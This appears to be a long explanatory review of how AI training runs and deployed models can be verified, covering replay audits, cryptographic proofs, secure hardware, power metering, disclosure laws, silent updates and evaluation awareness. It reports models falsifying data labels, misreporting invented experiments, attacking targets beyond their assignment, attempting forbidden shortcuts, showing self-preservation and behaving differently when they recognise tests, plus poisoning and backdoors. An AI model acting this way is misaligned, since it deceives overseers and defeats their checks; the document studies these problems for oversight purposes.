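OVIG covers only deviations visible in the gradients, and Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimiser state. OVIG's perfect detection rate applies only to segments that the committee replays. In the example, the committee replays 25 of the run's 500 segments, so it would have a 5% chance of selecting a single altered segment.

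To compensate, the company has to put down a deposit, which it loses if a segment fails. The paper's formula gives the deposit needed to make cheating unprofitable. With a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% risk of wrongly rejecting an honest company, each extra dollar the company could gain by cheating adds about $21 to the deposit. This may be practical when a company only wants to save on computing costs, but less so when it has a valuable secret to protect.

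Honest segments can fail too. The highest failure rate was 1.1%, when the researchers set the limits on one dataset and applied them to another. At that rate, if failures were independent, an honest company would have about a 24% chance of at least one failure among 25 segments. At the average rate of 0.055%, the chance would be 1.4%. An auditor should therefore investigate a failed segment before accusing anyone.

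### Recording every update

Full checkpoints take up so much space that developers can't keep one for every update. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside the training and records every update in a compressed form instead. The program hashes each batch of data. It also hashes a small set of weighted sums of the model's weights before and after each update, so changing even a few weights between updates would leave a mismatch in the record. The program re-runs about 1% of the updates on the developer's own machines and signs the results.

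This moves most of the work from the auditor to the developer. The auditor can check the finished record on one processor core without repeating any training. The developer's overhead is also modest. For a language model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. They replaced, added or removed training sequences without declaring it. The system almost always detected changes that were large enough to poison a model, judging by published experiments on poisoning. It missed smaller changes more often, as the sampling formula predicts. The memorisation test from 2023 was much worse at detecting added data, because a model can memorise all the declared data and still have learned from other data.

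The most vulnerable part is the program that makes the record, since it runs on machines that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour or modify it without breaking the record. Their mathematical proof doesn't depend on disguised code, but it requires a slower, cryptographic way of running the program. An auditor who suspects the developer would have to decide whether the faster, disguised version is secure enough.

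### When the declared data or code is the problem

A model can pass every replay and still have a harmful behaviour that came from the declared data or code. If the 250 malicious documents in the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues were in the committed data, a replay would reproduce their effect. Data that look harmless can also pass on a trait to a model, as in subliminal learning. Supposedly random numbers can hide a backdoor too, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved for simple networks.

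Verifiers still need tests for code and data designed to deceive a partial replay, a problem that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as unsolved. A successful replay is evidence that the declared run took place, but the auditor still has to examine what the developer declared.

A replay also covers only the runs that the developer declares. If another model wrote some of the training data, the run that produced that model may not appear in the records.

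Another difficulty is that the verifier normally needs the weights, data and code for every segment it replays, and many developers would refuse to hand these over. OVIG does not keep the data private during an audit. Training Witnesses does better because its replays run on the developer's machines.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a computation followed declared rules without revealing its private inputs. The developer expresses a training step as a very large set of equations and commits to the values in them. Random challenges then make it almost impossible to pass off false values as a valid solution. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presented the first proof of this kind for deep learning.

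Auditors can check these proofs quickly, but developers need a long time to produce them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU to prove a single fine-tuning step for a model with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At two minutes per step, a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps that originally took 20 minutes would need about two weeks of proving. Another system takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but the paper gives no model size for it.

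Both systems prove only low-rank adaptation, not the training of a whole model. The proof still has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, using exact arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for. For a model with 7 billion weights, proving one step involves about 2.9 terabytes of data in GPU memory, which the system has to process one layer at a time.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call proving the full training process "prohibitively expensive" for large language models. They instead prove that a committed checkpoint achieves a stated result on text that the auditor chooses. Proving the operations that their system covers takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof is a private form of output inspection, so it does not establish how the developer produced the checkpoint.

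*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that a complete proof of training can hide the data and weights but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Such a proof can also be valid even if the training data was harmful, a limitation it shares with replay.

### Secure hardware

Secure chips can produce evidence much faster than cryptographic proofs can. Some contain a trusted execution environment, an area that keeps a computation separate from the rest of the machine and signs a statement about the code that ran. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI chips could report the amount of computation, the data or the training techniques used in a run without exposing other details.

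An auditor who relies on such a report has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Physical possession of the chip usually gives the developer more opportunity to tamper with it. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to tampering, privacy and cost among the problems that need more research. Vandendriessche and colleagues chose not to use trusted execution environments in their platform, partly because researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from Intel's versions.

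In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign reports. They are confident that some version is feasible, but nobody had built one when they wrote. In April 2025, they noted that secure computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs that use several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. In 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus judged that hardware-based evidence was still not available at the scale of the largest training runs.

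### Measuring a data centre's power

A power meter on a data centre's supply cable does not depend on the developer's chips or records. Baker and colleagues suggest using such sensors to check whether the declared computations account for all the computation that took place. This could help reveal a run that the developer left out of its records, which replay can't do.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether a meter could distinguish training from inference, which is the work of answering users. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times. The training rhythm drifts when chips overheat or slow down, so the researchers used an algorithm that can follow a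 changing frequency in noisy data.

The researchers tested it on simulated power data. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not tried to disguise, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When they averaged over a full second, the high and low phases blurred together and the detection rate fell to 32%.

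A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the results from a whole day into one test. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms. Some ways of disguising the rhythm made detection less reliable, but the most effective ones also made training much less efficient.

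The researchers have not yet tested the method on a real data centre. They based the simulated training on published power measurements, but they had to design the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the meter would raise more false alarms. They mention that processing a large batch of requests offline could produce a rhythm similar to training.

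Power use can indicate that training is taking place but not what the developer is teaching the model, just as motor current in a printer shows activity but not everything that affects the printed part. Monitoring power would be most useful at a site where the operator claims to do no large-scale training. At a site with a declared training run, adding an undeclared data source would leave the pattern of power use much the same.

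## What developers must disclose about training

A developer has little reason to hand over its training data, code and checkpoints unless required to. The main rules for the most capable models are the EU AI Act, with its code of practice, and newer laws in California, New York and Illinois. The EU requires companies to describe how they trained a model, while the state laws focus on safety plans, risk assessments and serious incidents.

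| Rules | Information about training | What triggers a new report | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Description of methods, aims, data and computation | A material change affecting the model's risks; also every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | External evaluators test the model, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | None specified | A new or "substantially modified" model | None required |
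| New York RAISE Act | None specified | As in California | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | None specified in public reports; auditors see what they reasonably need | As in California | Annual audit from 2028 |

None of these rules routinely gives an outsider what they would need to replay part of a training run.

### The EU's technical documentation

Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation on them. Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists what the documentation must include. A company must describe its training methods, its key design choices and the reasons for them, and what it designed the model to optimise for. It must also describe the type and origin of the training data, how it obtained and filtered the data, and how much computation it used for training. For the most advanced models, it must add test results and,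 where applicable, a description of any fine-tuning.

Annex XI requires more disclosure about training than any of the American laws. If the travel assistant in the earlier example had a second reward for Northgate bookings, documentation that mentioned only the reward for low prices would be false. But the company writes the documentation, and Annex XI does not require logs, code or checkpoints, so an official who read only the documentation could not tell that a reward was missing.

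The full version is for the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, and for national authorities. Companies that build products on a model get a shorter version that includes the type and origin of the training data (Annex XII of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The public gets only a summary of the training content, written on the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*.

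### Updates under the EU code

The Act is binding, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance with it. Companies that sign the code must protect their documentation from unintended alteration, according to the law firm Freshfields. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. In a statement published with the chapter, the experts who led the drafting said they expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

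A company that follows this chapter must give the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on sale, and the company may not redact it unless national security laws require that. The company must update the report if it later has good reason to think its justification no longer holds. One such reason the code gives is further post-training that materially changes the model's abilities or tendencies. When the company makes such a change deliberately, it must complete the new risk assessment and report before releasing the changed model.

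A change in training matters under the code only if it affects risk, and the company is the first to judge whether it does. NASA is stricter about printed parts. It requires new tests for a new powder specification before anyone knows whether the change affects the metal. If an AI developer added an undeclared data source and its tests showed no difference, the code would not require a new Model Report, although the technical documentation would be wrong.

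The code mentions checking training data for signs of poisoning or tampering, but only as one example of how a company might gather information about risks. Companies must investigate serious incidents and eventually give the AI Office an analysis of the root cause, including the factors that contributed to the model's harmful output. Such an investigation could lead back to the training run, but it starts only after an incident.

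### Three similar state laws

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of the Illinois law's duties start a year later. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and place most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

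These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Its required contents include the release date, the intended uses, the results of risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators, but nothing about training data, settings or reward signals.

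A California State Assembly analysis called an earlier version of SB 53 "light-touch". That version required developers to explain their safety plans but set no particular standards for them.

A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. None of the three laws defines this phrase, but a large developer's framework must explain how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial. A developer could reasonably count only changes to dangerous abilities as substantial. A change that made a model flatter users much more, as the GPT-4o update did, would then not require a new report.

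The developer must follow the criteria it publishes. If a large developer breaks its own framework, New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. All three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could break this rule by lying about its training, but only if the lie concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

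Someone would also have to discover the lie, and an employee may be best placed to do so. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the California and Illinois laws protect whistleblowers but New York's does not.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Companies that follow the EU code must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if it injures nobody.

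### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of AI developers. From January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has followed the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. Under the enacted text, the duty to have a framework also begins in January 2028.

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Whether these include training records depends largely on the developer's framework. If the framework commits the developer to checking its training data for tampering, the auditor can ask for evidence of those checks, but the auditor has a much weaker reason to ask if the framework does not mention training data. A developer that avoids specific promises about training may therefore face a narrower audit.

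The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. But the law exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from public records requests, so legislators may have expected officials to obtain some.

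The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which could discourage the auditor from criticising the developer. To limit this, the law bans either party from having a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further by having the government license and oversee the organisations that carry out these audits.

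### Matching the tested model to the one in use

Even an accurate report becomes less useful if the company later changes the model without telling anyone. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether outsiders could detect such changes from public information. It defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects what users experience. The change may be to the weights, the system prompt, the safety filters or the way a service routes requests between models.

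The study covered nine providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One researcher scored each on 29 questions, such as whether customers could select a fixed version and whether the provider announced changes in behaviour. The evidence came from public documents, archived web pages and ordinary access to the providers' interfaces. The other researcher then checked whether the evidence justified the scores. When no provider met a criterion, they searched specifically for counterexamples.

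They also tried to connect each provider's latest safety evaluation to the model customers were using. This required a unique name for the tested version, continued access to it, and enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. They could not fully connect the two for any of the nine providers.

Seven of the providers published numerical safety results, and six compared results between versions. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, though some of its figures for dangerous abilities were the highest scores from several internal versions. OpenAI did not specify in its 40-page report on GPT-5 which of the dated versions in its interface the results described. DeepSeek kept the same model name through ten documented releases in 19 months.

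An exact name would not be enough, because the provider supplies it and customers have no public way to confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters match those that were evaluated. The statistical tests described earlier could reveal some differences, but six of the nine providers' terms restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that might discourage such tests.

The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall cite this as proof that fixed versions are practical. This system would help an evaluator return to the version they tested, but the evaluator would still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

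The researchers could examine only public information, and restricted access to Meta's interface made some of its practices hard to assess. Regulators may receive more information. A low score in this study is therefore not evidence that a provider secretly changed a model. The findings mainly show how little a customer or independent researcher can confirm without the provider's help.

### Proposed triggers for disclosure

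Abraham and Bucknall argue that terms such as "material change" are too vague, and propose three triggers to replace them:

- **Capability:** A provider would have to repeat its full evaluation if test scores or refusals changed beyond a set threshold, or if the model gained a dangerous ability.
- **Drift:** It would have to update its documentation if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shifted beyond a threshold.
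- **Component:** It would have to disclose changes to parts around the model, such as the system prompt, filters, search tools or routing, within a fixed period.

The numerical thresholds are illustrative, and someone would still have to decide which behaviours matter. A provider might also keep its model's behaviour stable on the standard prompts while the behaviour changed on others. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but accept that neither would remove the problem.

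The component trigger most resembles the rules for printed parts, because it applies whether or not a test detects a difference. But it does not cover training inputs. A new data source or reward signal would require disclosure only if the resulting model crossed one of the other two thresholds. A developer could therefore comply with all three triggers and still leave a change to its training run undisclosed.

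### Errors that developers discover themselves

A developer may learn only after release that its training went wrong. OpenAI discovered this with its GPT-4o update and chose to explain the error publicly. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company has since extended it to more training runs.

Some errors would be much harder to notice from a model's behaviour. Suppose a bug lets the graders in reinforcement learning read the reasoning a model writes before its answer, when the developer meant them to score only the answer. The model might then learn to write reasoning that pleases the graders, which would make that reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring the model for bad intentions. Tests of its answers might show nothing unusual, and the reasoning could look better than before. Checking the training code or logs would be a more direct way to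 find the bug.

Under the EU code, the company would have to update its Model Report if the bug made the risk assessment materially inaccurate. The code lists less readable reasoning among the information that may help the AI Office judge whether safety measures work. The state laws require developers to report a training error only if it causes an injury or leads to another listed kind of incident. Otherwise, the company could keep the bug private, but it could not knowingly repeat a claim about catastrophic risk that the bug had made false.

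### The dispute over wider access

A developer's choice of data and rewards may explain much of its model's advantage, and a rival who saw the training records could copy those choices without repeating the experiments behind them. All three state laws therefore let developers redact trade secrets from published documents. Developers may also redact information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

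This is a good argument against publishing the records, but a weaker one against confidential inspection. Under the EU code, the AI Office already receives reports that the public can't see in full, and Illinois lets auditors read the unredacted versions of documents that developers publish. An auditor may be able to do some checks without reading the secret, just as a printer's customer can compare hashes to confirm that a locked settings file is unchanged.

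Security is harder to reconcile with thorough checking. Every additional copy of the weights, data or code gives a thief another target. Illinois addresses this by allowing developers to insist that auditors work on their premises and to restrict copying and note-taking. But an auditor who can't take anything away would have to replay the training on the developer's hardware instead of an independent machine, and would need some assurance that the hardware's output was genuine. Liu and Sharma designed their recording system for this situation.

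Checking also takes money and staff time. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object that fixed thresholds would raise compliance costs and make it harder to update models freely. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, although the risks are not identical. The EU code limits the burden by waiving the six-monthly report if a model's abilities and tendencies have not changed. Replaying only a sample of a run's segments would also keep costs down.

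Governments would need people who can interpret what developers disclose. The lead drafters of the EU's safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and paying enough to compete for technical experts. Without such experts, officials might have the right to inspect a training record but be unable to tell whether it was complete.

Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for researchers who benchmark models in good faith. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Such protection could make it safer for outsiders to compare a provider's model with its published results, but it would not entitle them to see the training records.

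## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The usual acceptance tests for both printed metal and trained models measure something related to what the buyer needs, so a product can pass them even when the property that matters is worse.

This happens even without tampering. In *Mechanical Performance of Laser Powder Bed Fused Ti-6Al-4V*, Yasin, Stonaker and colleagues (2024) made two identical builds of a titanium alloy at the machine maker's recommended settings to test whether an old gas filter weakened the parts. It did not, but position on the build plate affected fatigue life, and specimens from the central region generally lasted longer than the others. Tensile specimens from all regions still met the required strength and elongation.

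CT scans of small samples from one build showed 73 defects per cubic centimetre at the centre of the plate and over 4,200 on either side. The density of these samples differed by only about 0.01%, because the average void had roughly the volume of a sphere 37 micrometres across. Neither weighing nor tensile testing would have distinguished the better metal from the worse. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update had a similar flaw, since it measured whether users liked the answers and did not detect the flattery.

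In both cases, a small change can also matter, whether it affects a few layers of a part or a few hundred training documents. Ordinary variation can hide the change, because sound steel specimens differ greatly in fatigue life and honest providers of the same model give different answers. Process records can help, but only if the person who made the change could not also falsify the records.

The differences affect how much an inspector can learn from the finished product:

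| | Printed part | AI model | Easier to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Each part is a separate object, and a strength test destroys it | Exact copies allow unlimited tests | Model |
| Internal detail | CT misses small voids | Every weight is readable, but few are understood | Model to read, part to interpret |
| Effect of a defect | Fracture mechanics gives an estimate | No comparable law | Part |
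| Standard of comparison | Specification and sound reference part | Often neither | Part |
| Response to inspection | None | Behaviour may change during a test | Part |

### Repeating a test

Each fatigue test uses up a specimen. Yasin and colleagues tested 20 specimens from each build at four load levels, or about five per build at each level.

Testers can run a model thousands of times. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, Apollo Research describes a simulated research task in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. With 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing this at least once. The older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs.

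Testers can also give two models the same starting point, whereas nobody can break the same metal bar twice to compare two loads. OpenAI, for example, took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept the earlier conversation unchanged, and had each model produce the next turn.

Copying therefore makes a model much easier to test. The results apply to every exact copy, whereas finding one bracket sound does little to rule out a fault that affected only the one next to it. But customers often can't confirm that the model they use is a copy of the one the auditor tested.

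### Reading the inside

Yasin and colleagues scanned their samples with voxels of 5 micrometres but discarded every mark under 20 micrometres, because marks that small might have been noise. In thick parts, the smallest mark that can be trusted is larger. An auditor with a model's weights, by contrast, can read every number exactly.

An engineer who sees a jagged void in a scan knows what it is and roughly why it matters, but a single weight among billions has no obvious meaning. Auditors need further tools to interpret the model's internal activity, and those tools sometimes give wrong results.

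They can still reveal things that the output does not show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a coding conversation in which an early version of the model could not run code but reported that one strategy had won "in my runs". Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to translate the model's internal activity at that point into text, which described an invented experiment.

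A model's weights are easier to inspect than a printed part, but a visible defect in a part is easier to interpret than a pattern in the weights. The backdoor theorem shows that, for some simple neural networks, even complete access to the weights may not be enough to detect a backdoor.

### From a defect to its consequences

Fracture mechanics lets an engineer estimate how much a void weakens a part under repeated load. A widely used relation, developed by Yukitaka Murakami, is

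σ_w = C · (HV + 120) / (√area)^(1/6)

Here σ_w is the fatigue limit in megapascals, the stress amplitude that the metal should survive indefinitely when the load alternates equally between tension and compression. HV is the metal's Vickers hardness. The area is that of the defect's outline viewed along the direction of greatest tension, and its square root is in micrometres. C is 1.43 for a surface defect and 1.56 for an internal one.

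The relation lets an engineer use a scan's detection limit to estimate the fatigue limit of a part that contains an undetected defect. Suppose a metal has a hardness of 350 and a scan would reveal any internal defect with √area above 50 micrometres. A defect just below that size would leave a fatigue limit of about 382 megapascals. If the scan could reveal only defects above 200 micrometres, the fatigue limit could be as low as about 303 megapascals. The engineer can then check whether the stresses in the part stay below that limit, with a margin for error.

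At stresses above the fatigue limit, a modest difference in defect size can accompany a large difference in fatigue life. Yasin and colleagues tested two specimens from the same build at a stress amplitude of 500 megapascals. One broke from a defect with a √area of 58 micrometres after about 63,000 cycles, and the other broke from a defect of 21 micrometres after about 715,000. But a third specimen, with a defect of 48 micrometres, broke sooner than either, possibly because of the defect's shape.

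The relation, which treats a small defect as a crack, is therefore approximate. Chiba, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) say in *Effect of Defect Shape on Fatigue Limit Evaluation of High-Strength Steel* that its use for high-strength steel needs further validation.

AI researchers have no comparable law that predicts a model's behaviour from a change in its training. The amount of altered data is a poor guide, since 250 malicious documents could poison models of very different sizes. The content of the data is also a poor guide, since training on lists of numbers gave a model a preference for wolves. An auditor also cannot add up the effects of separate changes, as the GPT-4o update showed.

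An auditor who discovers an undeclared data source may have to train one model with that data and another without it to find out what effect it had. For a large model, that could cost far more than any fatigue test.

### A specification and a sound example

The standard for printed Ti-6Al-4V, the alloy Yasin and colleagues used, sets minimums of 895 megapascals for tensile strength, 825 megapascals for yield stress and 10% for elongation. A drawing gives the part's shape and tolerances. The manufacturer can also compare the part with a reference print it has found sound.

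Some models have specifications of this kind. For example, a program that predicts a stroke patient's outcome can have a required accuracy for each group of patients. Developers of general-purpose chatbots publish long descriptions of the behaviour they want, but nobody can measure a quality such as honesty to within 1%.

A printed part is easier to judge than an AI model because its buyer can usually say in advance what would count as failure. In Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1, for example, an AI investigator conducted about 4,100 sessions, and another model scored the results on several dozen qualities. Anthropic cautions that the scores are often hard to interpret in absolute terms, partly because they depend on the chosen scenarios, and are useful mainly for comparing models. The audited model is then judged against an earlier one, which may have the same fault.

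### Models that recognise a test

Metal can't respond to being inspected. Under the same load and conditions, a weak bar is equally weak in a laboratory and in an aircraft. A model, however, receives its test as input and may behave differently if the input looks like a test. Researchers call a model's recognition of tests "evaluation awareness."

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a model might behave differently when tested. Training may have made it sensitive to incidental patterns that are common in tests, such as unusually tidy prompts. Or the model may use those patterns to recognise a test and pursue different objectives during it. Both make test results misleading, but a model of the second kind could pass every test it recognised.

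Researchers can measure how well a model recognizes tests by asking it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked up to five questions about whether each was a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

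The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best. A 2025 study had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model used tools, but it used different records, so the two sets of results don't show a trend by themselves.

A score of 0.89 could leave a lot of room for misleading results. If the model's ratings of tests and real interactions follow normal distributions with equal spread, a model that misbehaved only in the interactions it rated most likely to be real could misbehave in about 28% of real interactions but only 1% of tests.

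These scores have limitations. Li and colleagues treat a model's answers to direct questions as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. The real interactions they used came from public sources and may not resemble a provider's usual traffic. The choice of questions changed a score by up to 0.08. In one experiment, every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more realistic than those written by other models.

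### How often models mention being tested

Another measure is how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be being tested. This requires no leading question, but it misses any recognition the model does not put into words.

The table combines 2025 figures from Li and colleagues and from an online overview, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, with 2026 figures from OpenAI's report on Astra.

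| Model | Test | Share mentioning a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo's 2025 tests for scheming | Up to a third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Behavioural audits, 2025 | 10–15% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's 2026 tests for deception and sabotage | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same reasoning effort | Apollo's 2026 tests | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Apollo's 2026 tests | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's re-run coding tasks, 2026 | 2.8% |
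| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's re-run coding tasks, 2026 | 9.6% |

Claude models before Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests in only 1–3% of audits. Li and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during Sonnet 4.5's training. The rate evidently depends on the test as well as the model. OpenAI's coding tasks came from real work, which probably made them harder to recognise as tests than Apollo's invented scenarios.

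Some evaluators have already limited their conclusions for this reason. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Apollo could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception was partly due to the model recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of another model's alignment. Apollo gave one for Astra, but said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

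### How much recognition changes the results

Suppose that a model recognises a share r of its tests and never misbehaves in those. If testers observe misbehaviour at a rate x, the rate in unrecognised situations is

m = x / (1 − r)

If r is 41.1%, as in Astra's stated reasoning, m is only 1.7 times the observed rate. If the model also recognised most of the other tests without saying so, and r was really 99%, m would be 100 times the observed rate. Unstated recognition could therefore matter much more than the recognition that testers can count.

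The formula assumes the worst case, in which recognition always prevents misbehaviour. To measure the actual effect, researchers use steering, which alters a model's internal activity to suppress or strengthen the signs of recognition. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), an early study of this kind, found that the effect on safety behaviour was significant and differed between models.

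Steering in opposite directions can also give unequal results. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing recognition barely changed a Llama-based model's self-preservation score, but inducing it lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Before steering, the model used words associated with recognition in only 0.8% of answers, so there may have been little to suppress. Claude Haiku 4.5 used such words in 42.6% of answers and scored only 12.7% for self-preservation. The researchers could not steer that model, so they could not tell whether its good score depended on recognition.

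A model's behaviour also depends on what kind of test it believes it is taking. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning about requests designed to test its safety. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it interpreted a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it interpreted it as a test of its boundaries. When the researchers inserted such interpretations into the model's reasoning, 10 of 11 versions changed compliance in the expected direction. A single figure for how much a model's recognition of tests has been suppressed can therefore hide opposite effects on behaviour.

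The measured effects in Anthropic's larger models have mostly been moderate. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes steering that suppressed several signs that the model recognised a test. The steered model cooperated more with misuse, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. It still showed misaligned behaviour less often than two earlier models did without steering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 likewise reports "only modest behavioral effects", even though that model mentioned tests much more often than its predecessors.

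Recognition can also make a model look worse. In transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model sometimes took an unauthorised action while treating the environment as fake. In another case, the model gave an emotionally dependent user good support over many simulated months. The descriptions called the conversation a graded exercise, although neither the user nor the model had mentioned grading. These cases don't show how often this happens, because Anthropic selected the transcripts for review and the internal activity came from an early version of the model.

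The UK AI Security Institute faced the same ambiguity with Astra. In simulated security challenges, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in some runs, and it often considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute could not yet determine how much this affected the model's actions. The attacks would be weaker evidence of danger if Astra made them only when it correctly concluded that nothing was real. But models from other developers had taken such actions after wrongly describing parts of real environments as simulated.

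### The dispute over Astra's clean result

OpenAI gave Astra very difficult security problems with a forbidden shortcut to the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation was contrived and that Astra probably recognised that it was being tested, because it reasoned about grading in at least half the runs.

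This is a fair objection to treating zero attempts as proof of good behaviour. However, OpenAI found that when Astra reasoned about grading, it mostly considered whether the problem was deliberately impossible. Sol also reasoned about how the trap was set up, and still often tried the shortcut. Stated recognition of the trap therefore doesn't by itself explain why Astra did better, although unstated recognition might.

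The re-run coding tasks provide a better check because they were more realistic. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. A judge that compared Astra's re-runs with the original records mistook the re-run for the original 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

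Making tests more realistic seems more promising than telling a model that it isn't being tested. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers trained a model to produce a marker when it judged that it was being tested. Telling the model that the situation was not a test almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because developers can test deployed models too. Even when the marker disappears, the instruction may have changed the behaviour the auditor wanted to measure.

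### Who made the change

The printing experiments mostly concern an outsider who interferes with a machine, an employee who misuses access, or an accident that has the same effect. They are therefore most relevant to an AI developer checking its own training run after a suspected intrusion or bug. That developer can also replay parts of the run, which a manufacturer can't do with a finished piece of metal.

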